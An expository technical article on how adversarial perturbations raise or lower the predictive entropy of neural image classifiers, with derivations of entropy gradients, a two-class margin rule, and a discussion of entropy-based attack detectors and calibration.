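# How adversarial perturbations change the predictive entropy of neural classifiers

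## Entropy, calibration and adversarial perturbations

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes by giving each class a probability. Its predictive entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that an attacker computes to make the classifier choose a wrong class. Many engineers treat high entropy as a sign of a problem with the input, and an adversarial perturbation is one such problem.

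Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave two examples of using a fallback when a network's confidence is low. A hospital passes a case to a human doctor when its diagnostic network has low confidence, and a self-driving car relies more on its other sensors when its network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) applies this idea to attacks, treating a rise in a landmine classifier's uncertainty as a warning that its prediction is unreliable. A system that rejects high-entropy inputs is protected only if adversarial inputs have high entropy. If an attack lowers the entropy instead, the adversarial input passes the check more easily than many unperturbed inputs do. The check's value therefore depends on whether perturbations raise or lower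 entropy, and on whether they do so consistently.

### Logits, entropy and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the resulting probabilities:

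H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For the two-class output (0.9, 0.1), the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325 nats. An even split, (0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two classes, which is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The three-class output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.358 nats. The maximum for K classes is log K, which is 1.10 nats for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so an entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes.

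Confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of the p_i. It usually falls as entropy rises, but predictions with the same confidence can have very different entropies. Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes gives its top class a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 nats if one other class has all the remaining probability, and 4.15 nats if the other 999 classes share it equally.

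The margin is the top logit minus the runner-up. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie and the margin is zero. With only two classes, the margin determines both the predicted probabilities and the entropy. For example, a margin of 2.20 always gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325 nats. Two-class calculations are easier with a signed margin m, the logit of one fixed class minus the logit of the other, which changes sign when an input crosses the boundary.

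### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a population of inputs, so it implies nothing definite about any single image.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. For example, suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and zero, and the bins have equal weight, so the ECE is 0.05, or 5%. Guo and colleagues found that the networks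 they tested typically had an ECE of 4 to 10%.

Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax. The engineer chooses T on held-out labelled data, as the value that makes the correct labels most probable. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, work through the three-class output above: at a temperature of about 2.7, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), and the entropy climbs from 0.358 to 0.9 nats. They also give a short proof that the effect never reverses. Writing β for 1/T, they show that

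dH/dβ = −β · Var(z),

where the variance is that of the logits when one draws classes from the rescaled probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher temperature can never lower the entropy of a classifier's output.

Fitting T goes wrong if the classifier makes no errors on the held-out data, because the best T is then zero and every output becomes fully confident. Mattei and Loureiro therefore suggest a constraint that stops the rescaled model from being more confident than the original. A more serious limitation here is that, as Guo and colleagues state, the method assumes that the held-out inputs and the later ones come from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs that violate this assumption.

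### Perturbations, budgets and four kinds of attack

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has deliberately perturbed to cause a misclassification while it still looks innocuous to a human inspector. Formally, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, subject to

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation, and p specifies the norm used to measure it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual norms. L0 counts how many pixels change, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in L∞, so each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier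 predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular wrong class. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to the gradients.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the classification loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, which direction makes the loss larger, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

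x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a much larger change in the output. In a linear model with 3,000 inputs and weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, changing each input by 0.01 can shift the output by up to 1.5.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller version of the same step many times, clipping the result back into the allowed budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They also use it for defence, through adversarial training, which trains the network on the perturbed inputs. PGD in this form is a full-budget attack, meaning that it does not stop when the predicted class changes. The loss has no upper limit and keeps rising as the correct class's probability falls, for example from 0.4 to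 0.004.

Minimal attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the classifier as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the class flips. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure of landing on the far side. Carlini and Wagner instead minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty, where Z denotes the logits and t the target class:

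max( max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t , −κ )

Changing κ can determine whether the Carlini–Wagner attack ends in near-ties or confident errors. At the default, κ = 0, the penalty stops decreasing once the target class's logit equals the highest of the other logits. With a larger κ, it keeps decreasing until the target logit leads by κ. For two classes, κ = 0 leaves the output near (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of about 0.69 nats, while κ = 5 requires a target probability of 0.993, which lowers the entropy to 0.04 nats.

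Entropy-targeted attacks aim to change the uncertainty score itself. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines the general attack as finding the perturbation within the budget that minimises or maximises the uncertainty, whether or not the predicted class is right. Lowering the uncertainty makes a system overconfident, while raising it can make the system useless, for instance by giving a doctor too many scans that appear to need a second look. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) studies attacks that raise the entropy of familiar inputs and attacks that lower the entropy of unfamiliar ones.

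### Detecting attacks with a threshold

The simplest entropy detector flags any input whose predictive entropy exceeds a threshold τ. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Engineers usually fix this rate first, because clean inputs are more plentiful than attacked ones. They choose τ so that, say, 1% of clean inputs exceed it, then measure the share of attacked inputs the detector catches. Even at 1%, a service that handles a million clean images a day would flag 10,000 of them. Some false positives occur even with a good model, because the input itself is ambiguous. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, for which the entropy should be high.

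Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false positives as τ varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores above a randomly chosen clean one. If three attacked inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two clean inputs have 0.3 and 0.5, the attacked input scores higher in two of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 here means that attacked inputs tend to have lower entropy than clean ones. Flagging low entropy instead would raise the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67, but only while attacks keep lowering entropy.

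An AUROC near 0.5 can also occur when entropy separates attacked from clean inputs well. If half the attacks push entropy below every clean value and the other half push it above every clean value, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet two thresholds would separate the inputs perfectly. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) uses a detector with both a lower and an upper bound on entropy. Neither AUROC nor accuracy with two thresholds establishes how well a detector works against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it.

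### Two opposed expectations

Some researchers expect classifiers to be uncertain about attacked inputs because those inputs are unusual. Smith and Gal examine the hypothesis that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial perturbations push inputs out of that region to places where the training data do not constrain the model. If so, a good Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights, should give spread-out predictions there. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common expectation that uncertainty grows as inputs become harder or move away from the training distribution, but reports the opposite under attack. *AEGIS* (2026), a detection system for vision sensors, still relies on increased predictive entropy to reveal malicious inputs.

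An input that is unlike the training data does not necessarily produce an uncertain prediction, because the softmax formula does not measure distance from that data. Smith and Gal themselves mention "fooling images", meaningless patterns that resemble no training image but still receive confident, low-entropy predictions.

The opposite expectation is that attacks produce low entropy. Smith and Gal argue that this is a side effect of lowering the probability of the correct class or raising that of a chosen wrong one, because probabilities must sum to one. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, treat low entropy as a defining trait of adversarial inputs. They observe that classifiers make few errors on natural images when entropy is low, but often misclassify attacked images even when entropy is very low. *Reinforcement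 Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) likewise describes gradient attacks as driving conventionally trained networks towards confident misclassifications.

This argument is sound for a targeted attack that runs until the wrong class holds nearly all the probability, but it holds less well for an untargeted one. Suppose an untargeted attack starts from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and drives the first class to zero. If the other two classes keep their proportions, the output becomes (0, 0.9, 0.1) and the entropy falls from 0.358 to 0.325 nats. If they end up equal, the output becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5) and the entropy nearly doubles. An attack that stops at the decision boundary ends even further from the confident error that the argument assumes. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* offers an explanation compatible with both expectations: white-box attacks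 use gradients to confidently suppress the true class, while black-box attacks, which lack gradients, push inputs towards the decision boundary, where uncertainty is higher.

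## What a first-order approximation predicts about entropy

A first-order approximation can settle part of the disagreement over whether attacks raise or lower entropy. It replaces a function near a point with its value there plus its gradient times the displacement. Applied to predictive entropy, it shows which logit changes raise entropy, which lower it, and how far an attacker with a small budget can push it either way. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and many attacks change the logits a lot. With two classes, the approximation is easy to compare with exact values, and the comparison leads to an exact rule.

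### The entropy gradient

A perturbation affects the entropy only through the logits, so the derivation starts with a change to a single logit. Raising z_j raises the probability of class j and lowers all the others:

∂p_i/∂z_j = p_i (1[i = j] − p_j)

Here 1[i = j] is one when i and j are the same class and zero otherwise. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that the probability class j gains comes from the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the output is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the second logit rises by 0.1. The second class gains about 0.0082, of which 0.0081 comes from the first class and the rest from the third.

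The derivative of the entropy with respect to each probability is −(log p_i + 1). The chain rule combines the two derivatives:

∂H/∂z_j = −Σ_i (log p_i + 1) p_i (1[i = j] − p_j)

= −p_j (log p_j + 1) + p_j Σ_i p_i (log p_i + 1)

= −p_j (log p_j + 1) + p_j (1 − H)

= −p_j (log p_j + H)

The third line follows because the probabilities sum to one and Σ_i p_i log p_i equals −H. *STAG* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for an image classifier that adapts itself to new data.

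−log p_j measures how surprising class j would be, and H is the average surprise over all classes. The gradient is therefore the class's surprise minus the average, multiplied by the class's probability. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) describes it as "the weighted deviation from the mean". Raising a class's logit raises the entropy if the class is more surprising than average and lowers it if the class is less surprising. Wang and colleagues show that a class is more surprising than average when its probability is below e^(−H).

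For the output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the entropy is 0.358 nats, and slightly raising a class's logit lowers the entropy only if that class's probability is above 0.70. Only the first class meets this condition. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is (−0.227, 0.185, 0.042), so the first-order approximation predicts a fall of 0.023 nats when the first logit rises by 0.1. The exact fall is 0.022 nats. The gradient's components add up to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

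The most probable class is never below the dividing line, because it has the lowest surprisal and H is the average surprisal. So, to first order, an attack that only lowers the top logit cannot lower the entropy. Attacks usually move the other logits too, and the gradient has a component for every class, which *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason minimising entropy sharpens the whole distribution rather than only separating the top two classes.

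### The covariance formula

To get from pixels to logits, let J be the Jacobian of the logits. It is a table with one row per class and one column per input coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that coordinate. A small perturbation δ changes the logits by approximately

dz = Jδ.

Multiplying each logit's change by its component of the entropy gradient and adding up the results gives

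ΔH ≈ −Σ_j p_j (log p_j + H) dz_j.

Since −H is the mean of log p_j when one draws classes from the predicted probabilities, the sum is a covariance between log p and dz. Each log p_j equals z_j minus a constant that is the same for every class, and a constant does not affect a covariance. The result is

ΔH ≈ −Cov_p(z, dz).

Entropy falls when the higher logits tend to rise relative to the rest, and it rises when they tend to fall relative to the rest. The temperature formula from the previous section is the special case in which each logit changes in proportion to its own value, which makes the covariance a variance.

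*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same identity to language models trained with reinforcement learning. The probabilities here are those of possible next tokens (words or word fragments), and the logits change because training updates the model's weights. The paper links the change in entropy to the covariance between the probabilities and the logit changes. This covariance stayed mostly positive during training, which explains why the entropy kept falling. The formula also applies to adversarial perturbations, because it depends only on how the logits change, regardless of the cause.

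A covariance can also be written as a sum over pairs of classes, counting each pair once:

ΔH ≈ −Σ_(i<j) p_i p_j (z_i − z_j)(dz_i − dz_j)

The factor (z_i − z_j) is the existing gap between two logits, and (dz_i − dz_j) is the change in that gap. Their product is positive when a perturbation widens the gap, so the pair lowers the entropy in that case and raises it when the gap narrows. The weight p_i p_j is large only when both classes have substantial probability.

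Suppose an attack on a prediction with class probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) lowers the first logit by 0.5, raises the second by 0.5 and leaves the third unchanged. The logit gap between the first two classes narrows by 1, which adds 0.187 nats of entropy. The gap between the first and third narrows by 0.5, which adds 0.020. The gap between the second and third widens by 0.5, which subtracts only 0.001, since both classes are improbable. The formula predicts a total rise of 0.206 nats, and the exact rise is 0.228.

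The formula's accuracy in practice depends on how one obtains dz. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) computed the covariance over the whole vocabulary and compared the formula's predictions with the entropy changes observed between training checkpoints of two language models. The formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error was 12.7% of the observed change.

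*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports much weaker results from a version that replaces the logit changes with a theoretical estimate based on the advantage, a score for how much better than average a response was. Its correlations with the observed entropy changes were generally small. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one used. If so, the problem was the estimate of the logit changes, not the covariance identity. The same caution applies to attacks, because knowing that an attack raises the loss does not determine dz, which also depends on the network's Jacobian.

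### How far a budget can move the entropy

Let g be the gradient of the entropy with respect to the input. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the entropy by the sum of g_k δ_k over all input coordinates k. To raise the entropy as much as possible within an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each coordinate then contributes ε|g_k|, and the total is

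ΔH ≈ ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. Reversing every sign gives −ε‖g‖₁, the largest possible fall. The two limits are the same size, so the budget itself favours neither direction. An L2 budget also gives symmetrical limits, with the gradient's L2 norm in place of its L1 norm. ODIN, a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, relies on a similar expansion of the classifier's confidence.

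These limits can be wide even for a small budget. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1 and the entropy gradient has an average absolute size of 0.005 nats per unit, a budget of 8/255 allows a first-order change of 0.48 nats up or down. That is more than the whole entropy of the output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Since entropy cannot be negative, the approximation must fail in the downward direction before the attacker uses the full budget.

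Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, perturb images to increase the entropy of models that answer questions about them. To make the answers more varied during training, they take one step along the sign of the entropy gradient, changing each colour value by 2/255 or 3/255. The perturbed images produced more diverse answers than the clean ones.

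Most attacks aim to raise the classification loss and change the entropy only as a side effect. An FGSM step raises the entropy through coordinates where the loss gradient and the entropy gradient have the same sign, and lowers it through coordinates where the signs differ. If the signs agree on coordinates that account for 60% of ‖g‖₁, the entropy rises by 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of the maximum change, which would be about 0.10 nats in the example above. If the signs agree on only 40%, the entropy falls by the same amount.

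Whether a small perturbation raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on the attacker's goal and on how that goal aligns with the entropy gradient at the current input. The first-order approximation gives no general reason to expect an increase or a decrease.

### The two-class case

With two classes, the relationship between the loss and the entropy is exact. Let m be the signed margin in favour of the correct class, and let p be that class's probability. The covariance formula has only one pair of classes, and it reduces to

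dH/dm = −m p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so the sign depends only on m. Lowering m therefore raises the entropy while the prediction is correct (m > 0) and reduces it once the prediction is wrong (m < 0).

The loss, −log p, has the derivative −(1 − p) with respect to m. Both the loss and the entropy depend on the input only through m, so their gradients with respect to the input lie along the same line:

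∇_x H = m p · ∇_x L

The direction that raises the loss fastest also raises the entropy fastest while the input is on the correct side of the decision boundary, but lowers the entropy fastest once the input is on the wrong side. An attacker who only tries to increase the loss will therefore first raise the entropy and then lower it.

Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, build a training method on this difference. A perturbation that follows the entropy gradient upwards stops at the decision boundary, where entropy is highest, while one that follows the loss gradient continues past it. A training example that crosses the true boundary between the classes no longer fits its label, so the researchers prefer perturbations that stop at the decision boundary.

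The table is for an input that starts at p = 0.9, which gives a margin of 2.197 and an entropy of 0.325 nats. The linear estimate uses the slope at that point, −2.197 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ −0.198.

| Fall in margin | New margin | Probability of correct class | Exact entropy (nats) | Linear estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.197 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1.197 | 0.768 | 0.542 | 0.523 |
| 2.197 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.760 |
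| 3.197 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.957 |
| 4.394 | −2.197 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 1.194 |
| 6.197 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 1.551 |

The approximation works well for the first unit of decrease in the margin, predicting an entropy rise of 0.198 nats against a true rise of 0.217. At the decision boundary, the linear estimate exceeds 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. Once the margin has fallen by 4.394, the two classes have exchanged probabilities, so the exact entropy is back at 0.325 nats, while the linear estimate is 1.19. At a margin of −4, the wrong prediction is more confident than the original correct one, with an entropy of 0.090 nats.

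Two-class entropy depends only on the absolute value of the margin and falls as that value grows. This gives an exact rule for attacks that lower the margin of a correct prediction. Such an attack raises entropy if it lowers the margin by less than twice its clean value, leaves entropy unchanged if it lowers the margin by exactly twice that value, and reduces entropy if it lowers the margin further. If the classifier was already wrong before the attack, any further drop in the margin reduces entropy.

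Under this rule, the change in entropy depends as much on the clean prediction as on the strength of the attack. Consider a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 5, which ends in a confident error with an entropy of 0.04 nats. If the clean input had p = 0.9, the entropy has dropped from 0.325 nats, and a detector that looks for high entropy would score the attacked input as less suspicious than the original. If the clean input had p = 0.999, its margin was 6.9 and its entropy was 0.008 nats. The same attack then raises the entropy fivefold, because the classifier was even more confident before the attack than after it. Temperature scaling divides the clean and attacked margins by the same constant, so it cannot change which of them is larger.

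### More than two classes

With more classes, the loss gradient and the entropy gradient no longer lie along one line, but part of the two-class pattern survives. Imagine an attacker who can move the logits directly. The direction that raises the loss fastest lowers the correct logit by 1 − p_y and raises every other logit by its own probability. Wang and colleagues derive the entropy change for a step in the opposite direction, which makes a chosen token more probable. Reversing the sign gives the formula for an attack with step size α:

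ΔH ≈ α (S_y − Σ_i p_i S_i), where S_i = p_i (log p_i + H)

S_i is the i-th component of the negative entropy gradient, and it is always largest for the most probable class. When the correct class is the most probable, S_y is at least as large as the average that the formula subtracts, so this kind of step cannot lower the entropy to first order. This holds for any number of classes and any such starting distribution.

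The guarantee no longer holds once another class becomes the most probable. For the output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), if the first class is correct, the formula gives a rise of 0.040 nats per unit of α. If the second class is correct, the classifier is already confidently wrong, and the formula gives a fall of 0.372 nats per unit. The fall is about nine times faster, mainly because the loss gradient is much larger when the correct class has little probability. The step size in PGD with sign steps does not depend on the size of the gradient, so this ratio does not apply to it directly.

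A real attacker changes pixels, and the network's Jacobian determines which logit changes are possible. Changing a pixel to lower the "cat" score may also raise the "dog" score, lower the "fox" score and change hundreds of others. The guarantee for direct logit steps therefore may not hold for attacks on a real network.

Targeted attacks can behave quite differently even in the simplified setting. Suppose an attack raises only the target's logit. The other classes keep their proportions, and their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, have a fixed entropy H_r. The entropy of the full output then peaks when the target's probability is

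p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(H_r)).

If there is only one other class, H_r is zero and the peak is at 0.5, the decision boundary. If probability is spread more widely across the other classes, H_r is larger and the peak comes earlier.

The effect can be large. The thousand-class output from the previous section had an entropy of 4.15 nats, with a probability of 0.5 on one class, here the correct one, and the rest shared equally. As the attack raises the target's logit, the entropy rises to a peak of 4.16 nats, where the target has a probability of 1.6%, and then falls. When the target and the correct class are equally probable, each has a probability of about a third, and the entropy is 3.40 nats. An attack that stops at the decision boundary would therefore lower the entropy by about 0.75 nats. The two-class rule predicts an increase because it leaves out the 998 classes that lose probability to the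 target.

The two-class rule is therefore most reliable when two classes hold nearly all the probability before and after the attack. If the classifier's output starts out diffuse, its entropy is high, and a targeted attack can lower it by concentrating the distribution long before the predicted class changes.

### Where the approximation fails

The linear estimate approximates the logits as linear functions of the input and the entropy as a linear function of the logits. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the first approximation is exact until the perturbation switches a unit on or off. The second can fail even when the first is exact, because the entropy is curved everywhere as a function of the logits.

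In the language-model work, the second approximation is usually safe because Wang and colleagues consider learning rates of around one millionth, which make the terms involving the square of the step negligible. An attack on a classifier, by contrast, can move a margin by several units. PGD computes a new gradient after each small step, and an analyst can likewise add up the entropy changes predicted at each step. A single estimate from the clean input can be badly wrong in four situations.

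**Near-certain outputs.** When p is close to one, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. At p = 0.9999, the margin is 9.21 and the slope is −0.0009. The linear formula predicts that moving this input to the boundary would raise the entropy by less than 0.01 nats. The true rise is 0.69 nats, about 80 times as much. A tiny entropy gradient is therefore poor evidence that an input's entropy is hard to change. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does not shorten their steps. However, rounding can turn a very small gradient into zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

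**Uniform outputs.** If all classes are equally probable, the entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The linear formula predicts no change for any perturbation, yet any perturbation that separates the logits must lower the entropy. The leading term is now quadratic:

ΔH ≈ −½ Var(dz),

where the variance gives every class equal weight. For two classes and a new margin of 1, this predicts a fall of 0.125 nats, compared with an exact fall of 0.111.

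In the two-class case, the slope of the entropy changes sign at the decision boundary, but a first-order estimate from the clean input keeps the old sign. This can mislead an attacker as well as an analyst. Suppose an attacker tries to raise the entropy of the input with p = 0.9 by taking one large step along the gradient. If the step lowers the margin by 6.197, the entropy ends at 0.090 nats, well below its starting value. Taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one would stop the attacker near the boundary.

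Random noise that is equally likely to push each coordinate up or down has an average first-order effect of zero on the entropy. Individual samples may still raise or lower it unpredictably, as Yu, Chen and colleagues note, but the change is usually small because the contributions from different coordinates mostly cancel. In the earlier example with 3,072 values, the largest first-order change was 0.48 nats. If every gradient component has the same size and each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the typical change is only about 0.009 nats, which is smaller by a factor of the square root of 3,072, or about 55. Tests with random noise are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the same perturbation budget.

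The average effect of noise comes from curvature. For two classes, if noise makes the margin vary around m with variance σ² and leaves its mean unchanged, the average entropy change is approximately

½ σ² p(1 − p) [m(2p − 1) − 1].

The expression is positive when the classifier's confidence is above about 0.82 and negative below that. On average, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the margin raises the entropy of a confident prediction (p = 0.9) by 0.009 nats and lowers that of an evenly balanced one (p = 0.5) by 0.031 nats. In a real network, pixel noise can also shift the mean of the margin, because the logits are not exactly linear in the input. This shift is of the same order as the curvature effect and can reinforce or cancel it.

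Curvature may matter more for adversarial inputs than for natural ones. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) expanded a classifier's confidence to second order and found that adversarial examples close to their original images were unusually sensitive in both the first-order and second-order terms. They also attacked image classifiers with versions of PGD and Carlini–Wagner that minimized the perturbation, which reduced accuracy to zero. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, adding noise to the attacked images or compressing them restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on ImageNet. Most of this recovery disappeared when the attackers took the defence into account. Still, a small random change often undid a minimal attack, so a linear estimate made at such an input holds over only a short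 distance.

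## What calibration settles and what it leaves open

Calibration on clean inputs does not determine whether an attack raises or lowers a classifier's predictive entropy. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on those inputs, but an attack replaces them with others, where the match may not hold. So an attack can destroy accuracy without lowering confidence or raising entropy.

With two classes, very small attacks raise the entropy of correct predictions and lower the entropy of wrong ones. Calibration determines what share of predictions are correct at each confidence level, and therefore how these increases and decreases balance on average.

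### The average change in a calibrated population

Suppose a two-class classifier is correct on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. For these inputs, the margin in favour of the predicted class is 2.197, and at that margin the entropy changes by 0.198 nats per unit of margin. An attacker who knows the true labels moves every margin by 0.1 against the true label.

The entropy of each correct prediction rises by 0.0198 nats, and that of each wrong one falls by the same amount. Average entropy therefore rises by 0.9 × 0.0198 − 0.1 × 0.0198 = 0.0158 nats.

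Equal steps are a reasonable model of FGSM, which ignores the size of the loss gradient, but an attacker could also take steps proportional to it. The gradient's size with respect to the margin is one minus the probability of the true class, so it is 0.1 for correct predictions and 0.9 for wrong ones. Wrong predictions are one-ninth as common but move nine times as far in the opposite direction, so the average change is zero.

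| Prediction | Share of inputs | Equal step | Entropy change (nats) | Proportional step | Entropy change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 0.1 | +0.0198 | 0.1 | +0.0198 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0.1 | −0.0198 | 0.9 | −0.178 |
| Average | | | +0.0158 | | 0 |

Both results are special cases of simple formulas. Let p be the confidence, m the margin in favour of the predicted class, a the accuracy at that confidence and s a small step size. Then the average entropy change is

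s · m p(1 − p) · (2a − 1) for equal steps, and

s · m p(1 − p) · (a − p) for steps proportional to the loss gradient.

With equal steps, the average entropy rises whenever the accuracy is above one half, whether or not the classifier is calibrated. For example, it would rise by 0.0079 nats for an overconfident classifier that is right only 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9. With proportional steps, the average entropy falls if the classifier is overconfident, rises if it is underconfident and stays the same if it is calibrated. The result for calibrated classifiers extends to more classes if the probabilities of all the classes match the observed frequencies, because the loss gradient averages to zero over labels drawn from the predicted probabilities.

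These averages include inputs that the classifier misclassified before the attack. If the attacker perturbs only correctly classified inputs, or lowers the probability of the predicted label instead of the true one, every small step raises the two-class entropy, regardless of calibration.

The formulas also assume that the steps are small. Suppose the attacker moves every margin in the same population by 6 instead of 0.1. The correct predictions become confident errors with an entropy of 0.105 nats, and the entropy of the wrong predictions falls to about 0.003 nats. The average entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.095 nats, even though the classifier was perfectly calibrated before the attack.

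### Wrong predictions may be easier to move

A further assumption is that, among inputs with the same confidence, the margin's sensitivity to the input is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. An attack with a fixed input budget moves the margin further where sensitivity is higher, so if wrong predictions are more sensitive, their entropy falls further and lowers the average change. With equal input steps, the average rise in entropy disappears once wrong predictions are p/(1 − p) times as sensitive as correct ones, where p is the confidence. This ratio is 9 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 1.5 at 0.6. With steps proportional to the loss gradient, any extra sensitivity among wrong predictions makes the average change negative instead of zero.

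Wrong predictions tend to lie closer to the decision boundary. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the prediction of a ResNet18 image classifier. The median was 0.00089 for correctly classified inputs and 0.00017 for misclassified ones, a ratio of about 5.3. If this ratio came entirely from differences in sensitivity, the average entropy change from equal input steps would be negative at confidences below about 0.84. But misclassified inputs usually have smaller margins, which also brings them closer to the boundary, so the difference in sensitivity at a given confidence is probably smaller.

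An older experiment, from *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), comes closer to the comparison the assumption requires. Qin, Wang and colleagues ran an L2 Carlini–Wagner attack on every test image in three datasets. They ranked the images by the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction, divided them into ten equal groups and measured calibration on the clean images in each group. The networks were a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 with 91.4% accuracy, a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with 79.2%, and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with 77.7%.

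Accuracy and confidence were both lower in groups that were easier to attack, but confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. Calibration error was generally largest among the easily attacked images and close to zero among the hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

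The pattern suggests that a confident prediction on an easily attacked image is wrong more often than an equally confident prediction on a robust one. That would violate the assumption in a way that favours falling entropy. The evidence is indirect, because the ten groups also differed in their typical confidence.

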